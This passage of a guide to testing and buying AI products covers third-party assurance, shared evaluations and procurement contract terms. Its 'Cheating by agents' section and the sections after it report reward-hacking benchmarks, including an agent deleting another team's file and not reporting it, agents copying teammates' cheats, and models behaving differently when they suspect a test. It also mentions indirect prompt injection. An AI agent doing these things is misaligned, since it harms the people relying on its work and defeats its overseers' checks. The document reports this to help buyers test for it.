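Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A buyer can check such a claim with the formula it would use for its own test.

The pilot showed that outside testing is practical, but not how good the products were. IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to join. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many products did badly or whether anyone fixed them. Of the 17 products, 16 were already in use, at least by a limited group, so most of the tests came too late to affect the decision to start using them. According to the OECD, the successor programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and continues to pair companies with outside testers.

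### From testing laboratories to hospital certificates

In US health care, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, at first promoted central testing. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues, several of whom led the coalition, proposed that independent laboratories evaluate medical AI for the whole country. Small hospitals could then have used test results that they couldn't afford to produce themselves.

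Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that the large technology companies and leading hospitals in the coalition might gain influence over the testing of smaller competitors' products. Central testing also can't replace a local check. The right alert threshold for the revised Epic sepsis model differed widely between hospitals, so any single threshold a laboratory recommended would have been wrong for some of them. A laboratory could still have screened out products that didn't work at any hospital.

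In June 2025 the coalition announced a partnership with the Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals and accredits them. The Joint Commission (2025) said the two would produce guidance, tools and a certification programme. Their first guidance, published in September 2025, recommended local validation and monitoring, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*.

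The Joint Commission's responsible AI use certification opened in June 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The voluntary program certifies hospitals, not products. It covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and staff training and transparency, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. CHAI published detailed playbooks to go with it, including one on managing outside suppliers.

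A hospital can't use this certificate to choose between two sepsis models, but certification may give someone there the job of testing them. Some respondents to the 2024 hospital survey didn't know whether their hospital had tested its predictive models, and a hospital preparing for certification would have to find out. The hospitals most likely to apply, though, are those that already test. Independent hospitals tested much less than members of larger systems, and a voluntary scheme gives them little reason to start.

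### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The UK has tried to improve the assessors. In its 2025 roadmap, the government counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but firms that provide independent checks made up a relatively small part of it. It said the quality of what these companies sold was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

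The UK government considered three ways to improve third-party AI assurance: certifying individual assessors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals because there were few technical standards for judging methods or firms. A group of professional and standards bodies would spend its first year on a code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need, and the information that clients should give them. The government also promised £11 million for new testing methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. The plan did not include certifying AI products.

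Starting with individuals is reasonable in a young market, but even a skilled assessor can't test a product without access to it. Assessors told the UK government that clients often withheld information, sometimes to protect trade secrets. Auditors in New York also had trouble getting data from employers and vendors. A buyer has more power than an assessor because it can refuse to sign the contract until the vendor gives the assessor access.

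A UK buyer has no official register of AI assessors to consult. It can ask a testing firm for a past report with the client's name removed, and check whether the report gives the number of test cases, the source of the correct answers and the errors found. The buyer has reason to be suspicious of a firm that has never reported a bad result.

### Who pays the assessor

Better training won't help if assessors lose business when they report problems. FedRAMP, the programme that authorizes cloud services for US federal government use, is a well-documented example. An outside firm must assess each service before it can be authorized, and the company seeking authorization hires and pays that firm.

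ProPublica investigated how FedRAMP came to authorize GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence because it knew they might leave them out of a report their client would read.

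Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully examine, and said Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings and had been open with its assessors. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said the payment system creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. Coalfire didn't answer ProPublica's questions.

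FedRAMP's staff spent years asking Microsoft how its GCC High service encrypted data moving between servers. In late 2024 they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the service anyway in December 2024, largely because many agencies already used it, and attached a report describing the gaps and the unknown risks. An agency that checked only whether GCC High was on the approved list would have missed the report.

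The case concerned the security of a cloud service, not the accuracy of an AI model, but Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, treats it as a warning for agencies now buying AI. The same incentive exists whenever a vendor commissions its own test. Local Law 144 has a similar weakness. The law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the result, but the employer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year.

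It helps if the buyer pays for the test instead of the vendor, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. A manager who has already promised the product to the board may also want it to pass, so the employee who hires the tester should not be someone whose project depends on the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

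For the 233 plants, the experiment made four changes over two years:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant couldn't withhold payment.
3. Independent staff measured some of the same chimneys again, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors made up or adjusted them.

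Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A buyer that adopts only the cheapest changes, such as picking a tester by lottery, might see little benefit.

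### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks could all work for AI products. The GovAI Coalition already collects vendors' FactSheets for its member governments. If 20 members wanted the same permit chatbot and each contributed $500, they would have $10,000, enough for up to 100 hours of work at $100 an hour. The coalition could keep a list of qualified testing firms, choose one at random and pay it the same fee whatever it finds.

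Repeat checks would be cheap. If the firm grades 200 of the chatbot's answers, the coalition could have someone else regrade 20 at random. If the firm had wrongly marked 10% of the answers as correct, the second grader would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes:

1 − 0.90^20 ≈ 88%

One disagreement wouldn't prove dishonesty, because competent graders also disagree.

The comparison with Gujarat is weaker here because an inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no equivalent instrument exists for the quality of a summary. The method works best where someone can establish the correct answer, as with a sepsis model or an invoice reader. It would also work for New York's bias audits, since a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same records.

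The plants had a reason to act on an honest report, because the regulator could punish them for exceeding the limit. Under Local Law 144, an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool. More honest audits would give applicants better information but might not change the tools. A group of buyers could put pressure on vendors by agreeing in advance not to buy a product that fails its audit.

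AI products also change more easily than factories. A vendor could replace the model the day after the test, and the coalition would have to pay for another test. An auditor can visit a factory and see its chimneys, but a chatbot often runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor could give testers a better version than customers get. The coalition can reduce that risk by having the testing firm use an ordinary customer's account.

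### Whether assured products work better

Honest reports help a buyer only if they lead to better purchases or better products. None of the studies of Local Law 144 tested whether tools treated applicants more fairly after an audit than before. The Singapore pilot had no comparison group, and its organizers didn't collect the results. The Gujarat experiment measured changes in pollution, but these AI programmes have had no similar experiment.

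Comparing certified vendors with uncertified ones wouldn't show whether certification improves products. A large vendor can more easily afford both a certificate and a good engineering team, so its products might work better even if the certificate contributed nothing.

A buying group could run a fairer comparison. It would randomly pick half of the products its members were considering, pay to have them independently tested, and show members the results before they signed. Six months later it would check every product in the same way. If independent testing cut the share of products with a serious problem from 30% to 15%, the group would need about 118 products in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to record how many products members rejected after a bad test, because otherwise the study would leave out the purchases that testing had prevented.

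## Shared reference evaluations

Twenty cities that pool $10,000 can have one permit chatbot tested, but they must pay again to test each competitor. A reference evaluation spreads the cost further. An independent body collects test cases, keeps them unpublished, runs every product on them in the same way and publishes the results, so buyers can compare products without running their own tests. The NHS imaging networks had no such evaluation when they chose their chest-scan software, so their panels had to compare written bids.

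### NIST's face-recognition tests

Face recognition has had shared tests for decades. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested systems from 14 vendors under a USA Patriot Act mandate, according to Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002). By March 2023 NIST had tested 341 submissions from 93 providers on searching for a face in a database.

According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, vendors submit prototypes from their research laboratories as compiled software, built to fit an interface that NIST specifies. NIST can run the software but not read it, so vendors keep their methods secret. Because NIST runs the software itself, vendors don't need to see the test photos.

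NIST used more than 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people for its 2018 report. Its 2019 update used mugshots, profile views, webcam photos and "wild" images, and named the developer behind each result. Developers can enter the tests for free. NIST allowed each developer one submission every four months and published a report card for every algorithm (NIST, 2021).

A search can miss a person who is in the database (a false negative) or return a match for someone who isn't (a false positive). One algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a false negative rate of 0.15%, or 15 misses in 10,000 searches for people who are in the database, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The rate applies only at one threshold.

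Buyers can use NIST's results to make a shortlist, provided they read the tests that resemble their own use. Neurotechnology's marketing page *FRVT 1:N Identification* puts the company's algorithm in the top 4% for matching mugshots, or about 14th place or better among the 341 submissions. The page also highlights border-control results. The mugshot ranking is useful to a police force that searches mugshots, but much less useful to a shop with a ceiling camera. The shop should look up the algorithm's report card, then ask whether the vendor will supply that same algorithm, since NIST tested a prototype.

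Even a well-chosen algorithm can perform poorly at a particular site. If a stadium scans 40,000 visitors, five of whom are on its watch list, a false match rate of 0.1% produces about 40 wrong alerts and at most five correct ones. Poor lighting would make the software miss more people who are on the list. A longer watch list would produce more false matches, because the software compares each face with more people.

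### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST started a similar programme for AI models in general, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and receives measurements of how leading models perform on that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules can ask to join. NIST keeps the data "sequestered" so that developers can't train on it.

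The programme began with three tasks, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 called "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| What the model has to judge | Test cases | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
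| Whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genetics score combines the two error rates with equal weight. If it is their simple average, as the name implies, a program that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than guessing. The model was there to show that the system works, and a buyer can't use one model's scores to choose between products.

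The public safety test weights missed events and false alarms differently. A buyer should check that it agrees with those weights, just as the housing office has to choose its own.

For non-expert buyers, the data-provider route may be more useful than the leaderboard. A group of housing offices could offer thousands of old repair requests with known outcomes and learn how several models sort them, without building any testing software. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it will take very few new ones in the first phase and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that, with so few tasks so far, nobody should expect a model's scores to carry over to new data, and that a result isn't an endorsement.

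### The US government's platform for trying models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the US government, has a platform called USAi that lets federal employees try AI models "prior to making procurement decisions", as GSA put it at the launch in 2025. USAi initially offered models from four companies, not including xAI's Grok, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*.

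GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said the platform allows "head-to-head model comparisons" and records how the models behave and how employees use them. FedScoop reports that agencies can see the resulting scores, including measures of bias.

Employees can use USAi to learn whether a model handles their agency's own kind of work, which they can't learn from a leaderboard. But if one office gives model A easy emails and another gives model B difficult regulations, their ratings will favour model A. For a fair comparison, each office would need to run the same cases on both models and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

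In March 2026, GSA announced a partnership with NIST to develop clearer and more consistent tests for agencies to use before they deploy AI systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will supply the measurement methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

### What medicine and law have so far

The test of Epic's revised sepsis model at four US health systems resembles a reference evaluation in some ways, but it covered only one company's product, so hospitals can't use it to compare the model with a competitor's. Results also differed widely between sites, so a medical reference test should take cases from several hospitals and report each hospital's results separately.

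Vals AI's comparison of legal research tools tested several products on the same 200 questions. A product that got 80% of them right would have a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%, so the test can't reliably separate products a few points apart. A bigger problem for most law firms was that the comparison didn't include the products they already had. Any test that relies on vendors to enter has this weakness, including NIST's. A tester can avoid it by buying an ordinary subscription, if the vendor's terms allow testing.

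### Cheating by agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests new models as they come out, without waiting for developers to submit them. Its researchers write the tests and publish every result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

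| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios. The developer's name is a poor guide to how much a model cheats, because two of Google's models are more than 50 points apart. If a vendor describes its agent as "powered by Gemini", the buyer should ask which Gemini model it uses and whether the vendor can switch to a cheaper one later.

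Small differences are much less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer has little reason to prefer it to Gemini 4 Neon on this evidence alone. Repeating each scenario five times shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but the test still covers only 25 scenarios.

How often an agent cheats depends on how often its work offers a tempting shortcut, so an agent that scores 4.1% and handles 1,000 repair requests a week will not necessarily cheat on 41 of them. Another danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of this. An agent that handles messages from strangers may need protection against prompt injection more than protection against cheating.

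The developers ranked in a different order in an earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus. AISI tested older models on different tasks, so its results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they make it unwise to assume that one company's agents will always cheat less.

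### Why a product may not match its model's score

Gray Swan and USAi test models, but buyers get products in which the vendor has added instructions, connected the model to other software and decided what it may do without asking. Instructions alone can change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that telling models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark greatly reduced cheating overall but increased it in a few models. A product could therefore do better or worse than its model's published results.

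Some products run several agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. Many agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A score for one agent working alone is therefore weak evidence for a buyer whose product uses a team of agents.

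Cheating can distort other published scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. In Kouremetis's study, when the models had no instruction against cheating, they cheated in more than a third of their successful results. Before relying on a high score, a buyer should find out whether the tester checked how the model reached its answers.

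### Saturated and leaked tests

When all the products do very well on a test, it no longer helps buyers choose between them. Testers call this saturation. If two face-recognition algorithms miss 0.15% and 0.20% of people, they differ by five misses in 10,000 searches, and a badly placed camera could easily cause more than that. ARC-AGI-3 is also saturated for the newest models, at least with the provider adapters.

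Test cases are easier to keep secret when the evaluator can run the product on its own computers. NIST can do this with a vendor's face-recognition software, but anyone testing a leading language model usually has to send the questions to its developer's servers. Replacing some of the cases each year limits the effect of a leak, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

Vendors can also tune their products to a test without seeing any of its cases. NIST's limit of one submission every four months still lets a developer try three versions a year and keep the changes that raised its score. The test uses millions of photos, so very little of such a rise is due to luck. The new version is probably better at matching mugshots, but it may be no better at matching faces in a dim car park.

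### Testers with commercial ties

Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, on 12 more benchmarks. A changelog entry from December 2026 mentions "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, and a buyer could ask what Meta contributed. None of this shows that the scores are biased. Publishing every result makes it harder for Gray Swan to hide a client's bad score, but the company still chooses which scenarios to write.

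Written policies can also leave gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI. He argues that the rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the rules can't stop a developer from influencing testers who want future access to its models. That pressure is weaker for a tester who can buy access like any other customer.

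NIST does not sell evaluations to vendors, which removes one conflict of interest. But as a government body, it depends on public money and on the priorities of the administration in office.

### Models that suspect a test

A face-recognition algorithm can't distinguish a test photo from a real one, but some language models generate text saying they think they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's model did this more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

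A model's suspicion that it is being tested could have a large effect on its score. Suppose a model suspects a test in half of its runs, and cheats in 1% of those and 5% of the rest. The published cheating rate would be 3%, but the rate in real work that never looked like a test would be 5%. Correcting the score of an actual product requires knowing how suspicion changes its behaviour, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios help, as does checking a sample of the agent's real work after deployment.

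### Whether published results change what buyers choose

The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. Neurotechnology quotes its NIST rank in its marketing, so it presumably expects customers to care. NIST also says its tests have helped improve face recognition. If that is right, buyers may benefit even without reading the reports, because vendors compete to do well in the tests.

Buyers sometimes respond to published figures. The US radiology department that piloted five AI tools had chosen them largely for their published accuracy. But NHS networks went ahead with chest X-ray software after NICE had warned that the evidence was too weak for routine use. They had government money set aside for it and a timetable to meet, and an independent league table might not have changed their decision.

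GSA is well placed to test whether its scores change which models agencies buy. It could show the scores to a random half of agencies for six months and compare what the two groups bought. It would also need to check whether the agencies that saw the scores were happier with their choice a year later, since a change of product isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Combining a published score with a local test

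A shared test is most useful early, when there are too many products for the buyer to test itself. If grading 100 written answers from one product takes 33 hours, testing 16 products would take about 530 hours. Cutting the list to three using published results would reduce that to about 100 hours. The buyer should drop only products that are clearly worse on relevant cases, because a difference of a few points may disappear on the buyer's own data.

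The local test then shows whether the published score holds. Suppose a repair-request tool got 95% right in a shared test but gets only 88 right out of 100 of the housing office's own requests. The office should rely on its own result. A tool that was right 95% of the time would score 88 or less in only about 0.4% of such tests, so something about the office's requests or the vendor's set-up is probably different.

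If the tool gets 93 right, the two results are compatible and the office can combine them:

combined estimate = (w × published score + n × local score) ÷ (w + n)

Here n is the number of local cases, and w is the number of local cases the office thinks the published result is worth. With w set at 100, the estimate is 94%, and the interval narrows from 86–97% for the local test alone to about 90–97%. The office has to choose w by judgement. It should be small if the shared test used another version of the system or a different kind of request, and zero if the office can't tell. Setting w to all 5,000 cases of a large shared test would be a mistake, because the local result would then hardly count.

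For an agent, the local test should include some tempting shortcuts. The office could ask the agent, in a sandbox, to clear a backlog of open repair requests, and check whether it books the visits or just marks the requests as closed. If the agent cheated in half of such tasks, the chance of seeing no cheating in ten would be about 0.1%, so half a day's work would expose a product as bad as the worst models on Gray Swan's list. Ten clean runs would still be compatible with a cheating rate of up to 26%. To confirm a rate of 0.8%, the office has to rely on the shared test.

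## Procurement rules, standards and contract terms

A housing office can test a repair-request tool carefully, find that it fails, and still have to pay for it. To make the result binding, the office needs a rule that stops it from using a failed product or a contract that lets it refuse one. Most rules in force in late 2026 require buyers to test products or vendors to document them but don't set a pass mark, so the buyer has to put one in the contract.

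### US federal rules

US federal agencies follow purchasing policy from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers buying AI, and a companion memo covers using it. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds disclosure requirements for language models. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has also written a contract clause, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

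| Rule | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Buying memo | New solicitations and renewals since about October 2025 | The agency tests proposed products before it chooses one, as far as practicable |
| Use memo | Agencies had to comply by April 2026 | The agency tests "high-impact" AI before deployment and stops using AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices |
| Language-model memo | December 2025 to December 2027, unless OMB extends it | The agency asks the vendor for a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad output |
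| GSA clause | October 2026 | The vendor lets the government assess the model and reports harmful changes within seven days |

The buying memo has the most detailed rules on testing. An agency that evaluates a product independently must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble live cases and be unavailable to the vendor. The vendor has to give the agency enough access and time to do this. But the memo exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memo would probably cover an office assistant with its own licence, because AI is its main purpose.

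AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect such a model can send it queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. An agency without machine-learning staff can therefore comply by running its own test cases. Giving the vendor the data is the weaker option, because the vendor sees the cases and runs the test.

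Agencies can sometimes avoid these tests. Small pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security's new policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management has told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

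The language-model memo is mainly about truthfulness and political neutrality. The model summary often includes benchmark scores, but the vendor doesn't have to report an error rate for the agency's own task. Under the memo, agencies should make the requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Any buyer could make an error rate material to payment in the same way.

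GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. It also overrides a vendor's click-through terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But the vendor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and a vendor could meet that standard with a model that is often wrong. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its normal regulation, and formal rulemaking will follow. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the government is also rewriting its general purchasing rules.

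### The EU AI Act and UK guidance

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it and state its accuracy in the instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Deployers that are public bodies must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

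The Act doesn't explicitly require the deployer to measure accuracy on its own cases before buying. For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. A buyer can also take on the provider's duties by accident. For example, a housing office that used a general chatbot to decide who gets emergency housing could become the provider of a high-risk system.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A buyer can get similar protection earlier by using the EU's model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, which turn many of the provider's duties into promises to the buyer. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Neither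 version covers acceptance, payment or liability, so the buyer has to write those terms itself.

UK guidance on buying AI is mostly advisory, but the Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to set at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million, whether or not they involve AI. They must also publish the supplier's results at least once a year. Many AI tools cost far less than £5 million, so the rule may not cover them. When it does apply, the public body chooses the indicators, which could measure the tool's error rate or customer service, such as how quickly the supplier answers the phone.

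### IEEE 3119 and the limits of checklists

IEEE, a professional association for engineers, published a voluntary standard for public bodies that buy AI, IEEE 3119, in 2025. The housing office could follow its main steps like this:

1. **Define the problem.** The office measures how long urgent requests wait now and considers whether a better online form would solve the problem without AI.
2. **Evaluate the vendor.** It checks the company's finances, its past customers and how it handles faults.
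3. **Evaluate the product.** It compares the vendor's evidence with its own needs and runs a test.
4. **Negotiate the contract.** It turns the risks it has found into terms, such as a limit on missed emergencies.
5. **Monitor the contract.** It keeps testing after the launch and acts on the results.

The order is sensible, but someone has to judge the answers at each step. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) argue that a checklist can help experts remember what to check but can't replace them, just as a pilot's checklist doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. They studied older checklists from Canada's government and the World Economic Forum, and spoke to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also had a Harvard research group look for ways to follow the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of these involved reading a requirement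 narrowly. For example, a vendor might say its model was too complex to explain when a simpler one would have worked as well.

Equal accuracy for different groups can also mislead a non-expert. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending is wrong about ten of 100 Black defendants and ten of 100 white defendants. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, but it would clearly be unfair if it wrongly rated those ten Black defendants high risk and those ten white defendants low risk.

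The objection is strongest for questions about training data and hidden bias. It is weaker for whether a product works on the buyer's own cases, because a housing officer can tell that a gas leak isn't routine. A checklist could also require more specific figures, such as the number of each kind of error in each group, which would let a non-expert spot the unfairness in the example.

Even large buyers struggle to find experts. Federal officials had trouble getting data scientists to evaluate proposals, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). Some of the governments Zick and colleagues spoke to had expert units, but their staff struggled to persuade other agencies to ask for help. A small buyer could hire an expert for one day to review its test plan and contract, which would cost much less than hiring one to run the whole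 purchase.

### A sample acceptance condition

The best time for a trial on the buyer's own cases is before it signs anything. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can sign a contract that takes full effect only after the product passes. Open Contracting Partnership's *Hacks for better AI procurement* also suggests buying just a pilot at first, or negotiating one within an existing framework agreement. The housing office's condition might read:

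> The supplier will give the buyer access to version 4.2 for 30 days. The buyer will run it once on 400 repair requests chosen at random from the past year, and on a separate random sample of 200 urgent requests. The supplier will not see either set beforehand. A request is urgent if the repair visit found a danger listed in Annex A. Unanswered requests count as errors. The product passes if it sorts at least 370 of the 400 requests correctly and marks at least 196 of the 200 as urgent. If it fails, the supplier may correct it and repeat the test once, on new requests. If it fails again, the buyer may end the contract and owes nothing.

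Before the test, staff look up each visit report and enter the correct answer in a spreadsheet. This takes 30 hours at three minutes per request. They then run the product, paste its answers into the next column and count the mismatches. The supplier gets a list of the errors and can dispute any of them. A surveyor whom both sides chose in advance settles only the disputes that could change the test result.

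The pass marks allow for luck:

| Tool's true performance | Chance of meeting that part of the condition |
|---|---|
| Sorts 90% of all requests correctly | 5% |
| Sorts 95% of all requests correctly | 99% |
| Catches 95% of urgent requests | 3% |
| Catches 99% of urgent requests | 95% |

A tool that is right 95% of the time overall and catches 99% of urgent requests would pass both parts about 94% of the time. The limit on retests also matters, because a tool that is right only 90% of the time has about a 24% chance of reaching 370 correct answers at least once in five attempts.

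An agent needs a different condition. The office could require 300 sandbox runs with no unauthorized changes to the records. Passing would suggest that the true rate of runs with such changes is below about 1%.

### Terms for after the launch

Payment should depend on the system passing its tests. For a licence that costs $60,000 a year, the office could start paying only after acceptance and hold back 10% of each quarter's fee until it has checked a sample of live cases. If a bonus depended only on catching urgent requests, the supplier could earn it by marking every request urgent. OMB warns agencies to check that an incentive matches the outcome they want.

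The contract also has to cover new versions. GSA's clause requires notice only of changes that make a model materially worse in certain ways, so the vendor has to recognize the problem before giving notice. OMB's buying memo encourages a stronger term, under which a new version has to meet the performance standard before release or the vendor goes back to the old one. The housing office could ask for 30 days' notice of any model change so that it can rerun its old cases. If the vendor licenses its model from another company, it may be unable to keep the old version, and the office would then need the right to end the contract without a penalty.

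A public buyer should secure the right to keep testing a product and to share the results. Federal contracts must let agencies evaluate a product regularly, for example every quarter, and can't stop them from disclosing test results internally. The disclosure rule wouldn't protect a city that wanted to warn other cities. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, so a buyer should ask for explicit permission to share them, at least with other public bodies.

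Vendors often limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. If an AI tool marks a request about a gas leak as routine and the damage comes to $500,000, a customer that has paid $60,000 in fees might recover only $60,000, even if the vendor was at fault. A small buyer may not be able to negotiate a much higher limit, but it can reduce the risk by having staff read every request that mentions gas, however the tool classifies it.

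To switch vendors, the office needs enough time and its data, test cases and logs in a format another product can read. OMB requires terms that protect agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor, such as help with the handover and clear pricing. The Open Contracting Partnership also suggests a guarantee period, during which the buyer can ask for corrections without paying for a contract change.

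### Small buyers and pooled purchasing

GSA can override click-through terms because it buys on behalf of a very large customer. A school that wants 30 licences will often have to accept the vendor's terms or go elsewhere. It can still run its own test during a free trial, pay monthly and turn down multi-year contracts. These choices give it some of the protection of an acceptance condition without changing the vendor's contract.

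Small buyers have more influence when they work together. Many vendors have completed the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets, and the coalition also publishes a template vendor agreement, so a town doesn't have to draft its own. But the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) points out that cooperative purchasing, in which governments join a contract that one state has negotiated, can leave many of them with the same bad terms.

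An existing contract can also prevent a buyer from adding a test. FEMA, the US emergency agency, used an existing contract to meet a deadline and found that it couldn't include the testing requirements it wanted after the award, according to k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*. A pooled contract could avoid this by letting each member run the acceptance test on its own cases before its order becomes binding. The group would negotiate the wording once, and each member would set its own pass mark.

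### Delay and the cost to small vendors

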